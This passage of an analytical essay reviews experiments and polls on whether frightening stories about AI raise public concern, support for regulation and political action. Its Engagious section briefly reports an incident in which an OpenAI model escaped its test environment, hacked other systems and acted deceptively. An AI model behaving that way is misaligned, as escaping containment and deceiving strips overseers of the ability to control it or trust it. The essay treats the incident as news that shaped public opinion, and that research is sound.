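Researchers could remove much of the selection bias by surveying people before and after a film's release and comparing viewers with non-viewers who were equally worried at the start. Experiments that randomly assign people to read about AI risks deal with selection more completely, but they measure the effect of a few minutes' reading rather than years of watching films.

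## Do frightening accounts of AI raise concern and support for regulation?

Researchers have run hundreds of randomised experiments on fear appeals, and in the past few years several teams have tested warnings about AI. These teams have mostly used news articles and headlines, which are cheaper to vary than films, so they have tested frightening claims more than storytelling.

### When fear appeals work

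Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations across 248 samples and more than 27,000 people. The effect was 0.43 for messages that assured people the remedy would work or that they could carry it out, and 0.21 for messages that did neither. The average person who received a frightening message with such an assurance therefore scored above about 67% of the comparison group, compared with about 58% for a message without one. The two kinds of message may also have differed in other ways, because the researchers were comparing separate studies.

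Fear appeals also worked better when they recommended something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, than something they have to keep doing, such as exercising. This suggests they may be more useful for getting people to sign a petition than for getting them to follow AI policy for years.

Making a message more frightening helps only up to a point. In 21 samples where researchers tested at least three levels of fear, the most frightening messages did no better than the moderate ones (the estimated difference was −0.05, with a plausible range of −0.34 to 0.24). Changing "blackmail" to "murder" in a video's title may attract viewers, but extra horror may not make an already frightening film much more persuasive.

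No type of fear appeal backfired on average, but some individual appeals did. In a 1966 experiment with 52 smokers, the more frightening message did worse than the comparison by 1.57 standard deviations, although results from such small groups are erratic. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), an earlier review that Witte co-wrote, concluded that strong fear combined with little confidence in the remedy produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject. This is compatible with fear appeals not backfiring on average, since a message can put some people off while still persuading the audience as a whole.

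About four-fifths of the samples in the 2015 analysis concerned health. The others had a similar average effect, and the 13 on the environment or society averaged 0.24. Bigsby and Albarracín's figure for such topics was 0.06, but they left out attitudes, which are easier to change than behaviour. Both numbers come from too few studies to be a reliable guide to AI.

### Before and after a warning

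In December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to make the public aware of threats to human survival, tested whether news articles and videos about AI and extinction changed people's views. It ran ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, asking participants the same question before and after they saw the material. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

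Before and after watching a news clip about AI and extinction, participants also listed three events that could wipe out humanity. On average, 40% ranked AI higher the second time or added it to their list. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers counted anyone who ranked AI lower afterwards as unchanged, so random variation between the two answers could only increase the total. The clip also primed participants to think of AI when asked for causes of extinction.

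The rise in the average estimate is better evidence, because it includes the estimates that fell. But the study had no comparison group that watched something else. If people who had seen a clip about volcanoes also raised their estimate for AI by two points when asked again, the warning would account for only 4.8 of the 6.8 points. Participants could also guess what the researchers hoped to hear. A reader of the published summary commented that people on Prolific, the website that supplied the participants, are unusually liberal and educated.

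The Observatory did not check how long the change lasted, but it cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If the same were true here, the average would end up at about 17%.

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, and the average estimate rose after every one, by between 4 and 11 points. Even before seeing the warning, 12.3% of people listed AI as a possible cause of extinction, up from 6.9% in December. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but 12.3 is 1.78 times 6.9, so the growth was 78%. The Observatory suggests that news coverage of ChatGPT was responsible. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because only the first included Dutch people, but the change shows how easily researchers who repeat a survey months apart could mistake the effect of the news for the effect of a film.

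A more recent experiment suggests that warnings can still change the views of people who have had years to get used to such news. Between January and May 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, randomly assigned 815 Americans to read one of five packets of articles. Four packets neutrally explained language models or recommendation systems. The fifth, called "Doomsday", contained extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, one comparing AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. Its 97 readers shifted their views substantially on questions about whether humans might lose control of AI, whether testing can make it safe, and whether its overall effect on society is good or bad.

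The researchers mainly tested whether readers respond differently when AI is described in human terms, for instance when a model is said to "think" and "make decisions". Any immediate effect was small. Similarly, Carpenter found that people judged autonomous weapons much the same whether or not they were called "killer robots". A text's claims about the danger seem to matter more than its vocabulary, at least after one reading.

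The Doomsday readers also began to use more human terms themselves when they described a conversation with a chatbot. A warning could therefore make people more concerned but give them a less accurate picture of the machine. That would be a problem for campaigners who want the public to worry about misalignment rather than about robots that resent people.

Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 for a session that averaged 38 minutes and excluded anyone who got more than two of nine comprehension questions wrong. Few people read the news that carefully. Participants answered right after reading, as in the Observatory's surveys.

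### Fear against hope

In an experiment for her master's degree at Oxford, Johanna Roniger tested whether a frightening article works better than a hopeful one. She randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups, one of which read no article, for comparison. She ran the experiment in 2023 or later, since two of her questions copy polls from 2023.

The other three groups read that AI was advancing rapidly and that future systems might cause a catastrophe because people misused them or because they escaped human control. The fear version covered only these dangers. The hope version emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope.

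| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| How high is the risk, from 1 to 7? | The fear article raised ratings most, followed by the mixed and then the hope article |
| Should a federal agency regulate AI, as one does medicines? | All three articles raised support. The hope article's average was highest, but the differences between the three could be chance |
| Should developers pause some AI work for six months? | The fear article raised support most |
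| Do you intend to read or talk about AI risks in the next six months? | The fear and hope articles both raised intentions a little |

Among readers of the fear article, 9% gave existential risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the comparison group. If the groups were the same size, that is about 27 people against 6. Readers of the fear article were also a third as likely as the comparison group to call the risk "extremely low". Readers found the fear article less credible than the other articles, which offset part of its effect.

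More surprisingly, the hope article did at least as well as the fear article at winning support for regulation, though apparently not by making people hopeful. Across the groups, readers who felt more afraid were more likely to support a regulator. Roniger attributes the hope article's success at least partly to its credibility and to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work, which is what Witte's model would predict.

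More frightened readers tended to support a six-month pause in AI development, while more hopeful readers tended to oppose it. Good news about safety research may make a regulator seem capable but a pause seem unnecessary. If so, campaigners would have to decide which policy they want before choosing an emotional tone. The makers of *The AI Doc*, who call for product testing, liability and international limits, might need a different film from campaigners who want development to stop.

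These explanations are less certain than the basic comparisons. Roniger randomly assigned which article people read, but not their fear, hope or confidence in regulation. People who already wanted a regulator might have been more likely both to believe the article and to expect regulation to work. She also wrote only one article of each kind, so the articles may have differed in more than tone.

She also notes that this was her first study of this kind and that she had one summer to write it up. She says she tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had difficulty choosing between statistical methods, and she asks readers to interpret the results with caution. The finding that reading any of the articles raised support for a regulator depends least on those choices.

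Roniger also observed that Republicans already rated the risks of AI higher but were less supportive of regulating it. A film that only frightened them more would not address why they were less supportive.

The Observatory's surveys of April 2023 give some support to her point about credibility. Among participants who saw an item from *The Economist*, CNBC, CNN or *Time*, more than 80% had some trust in the outlet and about half then moved AI up their list of extinction risks. For two Fox News items, the figures were around 58% and only about 30%. But the Fox video raised the average estimate of the likelihood of extinction by about 8 points, as much as *The Economist* did. *Time* published both the article with the largest rise, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and one of those with the smallest. Only 50 people saw each item, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

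### One victim or many

Charities have long known that people respond more strongly to one named child than to a statistic about thousands. Researchers tested whether this applies to AI by giving 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a danger such as biased facial recognition, faked videos, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. For each danger, one version followed an individual victim and the other used statistics to show the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the stories with ChatGPT in June 2023.

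All the stories raised readers' concern, and those about an individual raised it more. This difference is stronger evidence than the overall rise because it is harder to explain by participants' wish to please the researchers. Both groups answered the same questions before and after a worrying story, so they had much the same reason to please them.

Readers rated the stories about individuals as more vivid, and a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, attributed their advantage to that vividness. The evidence for this explanation is weaker, because the researchers varied the victim and not the vividness, so readers may have called a story vivid because it had upset them. A richer medium does not seem to have the same effect, and a person whom readers can imagine may matter more than moving images. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that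 fear appeals with pictures or video did no better than text, and the AI-generated video about foreign policy was no more effective than a detailed page of writing.

This makes it harder to warn about extinction, which would have billions of victims but has had none yet, though fiction can invent a victim. The most compelling story in the experiment was about a person harmed by a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. Roher does something similar in *The AI Doc* by making the film about the child he is expecting.

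Stories about a victim can also draw attention towards the dangers that are easiest to dramatise. Readers of the nerve agent story learn that a malicious person could use AI to make a weapon, but they don't learn why an AI might pursue a goal nobody intended. Campaigners who choose stories only by how much concern they produce will probably neglect misalignment.

### Who moved at Harvard

Kestin and Soares surveyed people before and after a Harvard book event on 11 March 2026. Among the 89 who answered both times, the mean estimate of the chance that AI would kill or permanently disempower humanity rose by about six points, and 54 people gave the same answer twice. The number who put the risk at 40% or higher rose from about 51 to 58. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but the survey's weak design made this change look large, since the form offered only seven ranges and the median moved from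 one range to the next.

The contrast between newcomers and experts depends on even fewer people. Only 15 attendees had heard just a little about the subject, and the 20% of experts who lowered their estimates were two out of ten.

Between the two surveys, 29 people raised their answers and 6 lowered them. Kestin and Soares calculate that these changes were 3,734 times more likely if the event tended to push answers upwards than if rises and falls were equally likely, so chance is a poor explanation. The calculation doesn't distinguish between people whom the arguments convinced and people who felt, after an hour with Soares, that they ought to give a higher answer. It also leaves out people who didn't answer twice. About 180 people attended, and 40 completed only the first survey, some of whom may have been unconvinced and left early.

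The audience was also not representative of the public. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question about the chance of extinction was 5%. The Harvard form told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and the researchers' survey did not, so the wording may explain part of the gap between the two groups' estimates.

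Other evidence suggests that specialists are hard to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts who read passages about AI safety became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They thought most highly of a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, who had the idea for *Slaughterbots*.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

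A frightening story that raises concern about extinction could still do harm if it made people care less about what AI is already doing. Emily Bender, who appeared in *The AI Doc* and then criticised it, made this objection with Alex Hanna in *Scientific American* in 2023. *Nature*'s editors agreed that year, writing in an editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Critics also say such talk benefits technology companies by drawing attention to imagined future systems and away from the ones they sell.

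Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the objection in three experiments with 10,800 people. They surveyed 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Britons and 1,500 Americans on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A comparison group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*.

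The table gives the effect of the existential headlines compared with no headlines. "Could cause" refers to ratings of what AI is capable of causing.

| What people rated | Experiment and scale | Change | After correction for many tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause existential harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Clear |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Clear |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | Could be chance |
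| AI could cause immediate harm | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Clear |
| | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | Could be chance |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | Could be chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | Could be chance |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | Could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | Could be chance |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments. If they had accepted any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, they could have expected three or four predictions to seem confirmed even if all 69 were false (69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5), so they applied a stricter standard.

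If talk of extinction distracted people from immediate harms, their ratings of those harms should have fallen, but only one rating did. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten. That result narrowly missed the stricter standard, and in June the difference was small and in the opposite direction. Most of the other estimates lean towards more concern about immediate harms, which may mean that a warning about one danger makes people slightly warier of AI in general.

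Respondents still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' argument that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health.

Participants read just five headlines, which raised belief in existential harm by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A two-hour film might displace other worries even though headlines don't, but it would have to reverse the pattern in these experiments, not just strengthen it.

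A better reply is that a respondent can rate both dangers nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has a limited number of days for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

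Hoes was similarly careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Governments can address both at once, as Biden's executive order of October 2023 did by covering fake images and safety tests for the most powerful systems. We don't know what else the order might have included if officials had spent less time on catastrophe.

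## Does concern about AI turn into action and policy?

Voters have limited attention too. The online magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

A quarter of all voters expected extinction but didn't put AI in their top two priorities, while about 2% expected extinction and did put AI there. AI was therefore a priority for about 7% of those who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) and about 5% of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). These figures are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had very little effect on what people wanted politicians to work on.

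### Why worry doesn't become a priority

The form of the question explains part of the gap. Someone who worries about AI, the rent and a parent's hospital bills can't name all three when asked for their top two issues. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, let people choose as many issues as they liked when it surveyed 1,119 adults on 8–12 October. AI was among the issues most important to their vote for 35%, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), compared with 85% for the economy, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran. On election day, 3 November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*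 (2026). The remaining 30% or so were split among all other issues, including AI.

A rent increase also takes effect on a known date, while nobody can say when extinction would happen. Jain argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then change quickly. He compares this to abortion. Polls showed that Americans didn't want the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, but they didn't show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans until the court had made it.

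Voters also need a way to act on their concern. In July 2026, 51% of adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Voters who see no difference between two candidates on AI have good reason to choose between them on something else, even if AI frightens them. This fits Witte's point about efficacy, as well as Roniger's finding that people with more confidence in regulation tended to support it more.

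Congressional staffers also expected AI to be a low priority for voters. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), senior staffers predicted in the spring which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included the cost of living.

### Ranking eighteen messages

Campaigners who want to make AI a higher priority have to decide which danger to talk about. On 20 and 21 October 2025, the Seismic Foundation and its partners asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

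Suppose that one question offers messages about losing your job, a chatbot harming your child, a terrorist using AI to build a weapon, and AI wiping out humanity. You choose the job as most compelling and extinction as least. Four messages make six pairs, and your two choices settle five of them. Only the order of the child and the weapon remains unknown. A simple way to score a message over many such questions is

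score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown.

If a message appeared 100 times and people chose it as most compelling 40 times and as least compelling 10 times, it would score 0.3. More than a thousand people answered 15 questions each, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often rejected messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. People aged 18 to 24 ranked it a little higher, fourth of the six themes.

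The method is good at separating concerns that look about equal in an ordinary poll. In the group's June 2025 survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, and other polls put concern about losing control of AI at around 60%. When people had to choose between these concerns, their answers showed which they found more compelling.

But a score only compares a message with the others in the test. Every question produces one top choice and one bottom choice, so the scores must average zero, and one of the six themes must come last even if all of them would move people to act. Suppose everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling than the extinction message. The test would give the same result whether the two messages would persuade 6 and 5 people in 100 to sign a petition, 60 and 5, or none at all. Nobody in the study received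 a petition to sign, so Trippenbach and colleagues go too far when they conclude that it identifies the topics that "truly drive action".

Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups give a reason for doubt. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. The results also depended on wording. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. An average can also hide a small group strongly moved by a message, and a campaign may need a few thousand committed people more than mild approval from millions. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that warnings of extinction brought people like them into the field.

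### Why might extinction have come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid reminders of death and may dismiss the message to protect themselves. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario like *AI 2027*, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, feels unrealistic. Finally, they engage most easily with information they can relate to their own experience, and they have experienced nothing like an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred all this from research on other subjects and have no direct experimental evidence about AI.

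*The Day After* is an obvious difficulty for their argument, because nuclear war is also an existential threat and they count the film as a success. They recognise this in a footnote and reply that nuclear war was not remote from experience in 1983, since schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many millions of people had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

That reply relies entirely on personal experience and weakens the explanation about death. *The Day After* reminded viewers of death for most of an evening, and about 100 million Americans watched it. If familiarity was enough to overcome their avoidance, fear of death is not much of a barrier by itself. The message test supports the same conclusion, because the successful messages about children led focus groups to bring up two teenagers who had killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots.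 A defender of the theory could answer that it concerns reminders of one's own death, which a message about somebody's child may not provide.

People can understand the danger of nuclear war without grasping exponential growth, so the film can't test that explanation. In The Argument's poll, which is more relevant, people who considered extinction likely gave AI only slightly higher priority than other people did. The gap should have been much larger if the main obstacle were that people find the scenario unrealistic.

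The lack of a personal reference point fits the evidence best, but the bombed cities mentioned in the footnote are the wrong example of one. They were in Europe and Asia, and most viewers of *The Day After* were Americans who had never lived in them. A simpler possibility is that the film itself provided the connection by showing a farming family in Missouri preparing for a wedding. If so, a film could do the same for AI, and the low score of a one-sentence message about extinction is weak evidence of how a good story would do.

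According to the footnote, the film also changed opinion and policy. But studies at the time found a few weeks of extra attention and no change in policy preferences, so the film is at most a weak exception to the rule that frightened people rarely mobilise.

### Intending to sign and signing

A larger experiment, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), did offer people something to sign. It surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. Participants were randomly assigned to read one of three statements by a fictitious politician, or no statement. In the pessimistic statement, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions and promised to protect workers. In the optimistic one, he or she predicted new jobs and promised to promote AI. The balanced statement combined the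 two.

Everyone then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three petitions, which matched the statements. At the end of the survey, those who had chosen a petition got a link to the real one on Change.org. The researchers had added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that early signers wouldn't feel exposed.

| Statement | Demand for government intervention | Willingness to sign any petition |
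| --- | --- | --- |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | No clear change |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −3.0 points |

The changes are relative to people who read no statement, 64% of whom already wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement was about jobs, the theme that did best in the message test a year later. It changed what people wanted from government but did not detectably make them more willing to sign a petition, possibly because the politician had just promised to deal with the problem, which could make a petition seem unnecessary.

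Almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. That is roughly 340 signatures from 4,900 people who had said minutes earlier that they would sign, or one in 14. Some of the drop occurred because the link came at the end, as the polling company wouldn't allow it sooner. Still, campaigners rarely get better conditions, since participants had just thought about AI at length, had chosen a petition and needed only to click. Battiston and colleagues calculate that 3% of the American population would amount to 6.8 million signatures, but most Americans will never be asked to sign under those conditions.

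The researchers could not match the signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so they could test the statements' effect only on stated intentions. Of those who actually signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

When 2,991 participants answered a second survey about two months later, the statements no longer affected their policy preferences. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, so people had other things to think about, as they would during any campaign.

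Battiston and colleagues use these results to explain why parties had said so little about AI. Politicians look for issues that divide voters in their favour, but the statements moved people's views towards the middle, and nobody yet knows which workers will lose out. This cycle is hard to break because voters don't prioritise an issue on which the parties look the same, and the parties see no benefit in taking different positions.

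### Adding a real incident

By the summer of 2026, campaigners could cite more than predictions. The research firm Engagious ran dial tests on 28 and 29 July and again on 13 and 20 August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In these tests, people turn a dial up or down as they listen so that researchers can see which passages persuade them.

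Engagious's July script supported its warning of catastrophe with statements by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the statements fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the two rounds, the full story emerged of an OpenAI model that had escaped its closed test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. People call it the Hugging Face incident, after the company that hosts AI models online. Engagious replaced the executives' statements with this story, and *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified.

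The script that worked began with present harms such as lost jobs, data centres and damage to children. It then told the story of the incident, turned to future catastrophe, and ended with specific rules, including government testing, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch". In Witte's terms, it presented a threat that was personally relevant to the audience, followed by a remedy.

This is a practitioner's account, with no published scores or number of participants, and it can't show how much of the improvement came from the incident. Engagious also changed other things between the rounds. It replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, and it openly acknowledged that the danger sounded like science fiction. The August groups had also lived through two or three more weeks of news. A proper test would have randomly assigned people to one script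 or the other in the same week.

After hearing about the incident, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. The script had invited such comparisons by mentioning Hollywood, but they don't seem to have made people dismiss the danger. Old films may have helped them picture an event that they now had reason to believe.

In July, participants supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten people to win their agreement. Frightening them would help only if it made them care more or do more, which Engagious didn't measure. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone would enforce the rules.

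### What moved opinion in 2026?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), published in October, reports that 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in late September that AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), from the same week, found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures don't show whether the year's frightening events or film caused the concern.

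But Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same figure for February, before *The AI Doc* opened in cinemas. YouGov (2026) found a higher figure in May.

| Fieldwork in 2026 | Pollster | Answer | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17–23 February | Pew Research Center | AI is advancing too quickly | 63% |
| 9–11 May | YouGov | AI is moving too fast | 71% |
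| 29 May–3 June | The Argument (Jain) | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| 24–27 September | Quinnipiac University Poll | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| 24–28 September | AP-NORC (Labow) | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The similarity between Pew's 63% and AP-NORC's 64% doesn't prove that opinion stayed the same. Pew recorded 16% as "not sure", whereas AP-NORC's three substantive answers add up to 99%. Without the unsure people, Pew's figure would be 75% (63 ÷ 84), and opinion would seem to have softened by September. The figures of 27% in June and 73% in September also don't show that fear of extinction jumped, because a person can be somewhat concerned about a disaster they think is unlikely.

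Headlines also vary in how they describe poll results. In mid-September, Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of people in a poll saw a moderate risk. Two days later, Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) covered what was apparently the same poll.

Comparisons within a single pollster's surveys are safer, and their results are mixed. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, according to Gallup (2026). YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported rising concern in September. Quinnipiac, however, found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March. Worry about extinction was also growing before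 this year's events. YouGov (2025) found more people concerned about AI ending the human race than it had in March 2025, which counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that there was no strong evidence of such growth. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that comparable long-run figures are rare.

If concern did rise over the summer, several developments that came close together could have caused it. The Hugging Face story had emerged by mid-August. *The AI Doc* reached Netflix on 15 September, and by then company leaders were publicly calling for a slowdown. Quinnipiac and AP-NORC started interviewing on 24 September, during an election campaign in which data centres featured prominently. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, mention the incidents' theme of lost control, the executives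 and the campaign in a single paragraph, and any of these could have influenced AP-NORC's respondents.

*The AI Doc* must have had only a small direct effect on national opinion. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, or nearly 8 million of America's roughly 270 million adults. A film would have to change that many minds for its effect to be distinguishable from noise in one such poll. *The AI Doc* sold a little over 100,000 tickets in its first two weeks, so converting every buyer would have raised the national figure by only about 0.04 points. Netflix added an unknown number of viewers, but the effect would be detectable only if that audience were very large and a high proportion of it changed their minds.

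Films can also work indirectly, through news coverage and conversation, as the publicity for *The Day After* apparently did. These effects reach people who never saw the film, so a comparison between viewers and non-viewers would miss them. A film and a real incident can also reinforce each other. For example, a film alone might raise concern by one point and an incident alone by two, but the two together might raise it by six because people who have seen the film take the incident more seriously. The extra three points come from the combination, so no amount of polling could divide them fairly between the film and the incident.

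### Would jobs still come first?

No repeat of the message test seems to be available, so there is only indirect evidence on whether its ranking still holds. Gallup's figures show that jobs remain a strong theme. But in AP-NORC's September poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. A year earlier, existential risk had trailed far behind jobs.

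This tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because people could rate both goals highly without choosing between them. "Human control" also sounds milder than extinction, and some people might support it with smaller problems in mind, such as a chatbot that refuses insurance claims. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous AI agents. That resembles the 2025 ranking, in which weapons of mass destruction ranked above existential risk.

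Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of warnings about extinction, then rose in August 2025 with news of a teenager's suicide. In October 2025 there was no comparable example of an AI escaping control, but now there is, so the gap between jobs and loss of control has probably narrowed, particularly for messages that describe a real incident. Jobs and children are still safer topics to begin with, and Engagious put both before the incident in its script.

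A message that gets people to act can still lead to the wrong policy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability, which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They admit that it might lead only to age limits. Opposition to data centres has the same problem. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 72% opposed building one in their community, and 30% of registered voters told Gallup that data-centre construction was extremely important to their vote for Congress. People can act on this concern at local planning meetings, which is true of few other worries about AI. But if a town rejects a data centre, the company can still build it elsewhere and train the same model there.
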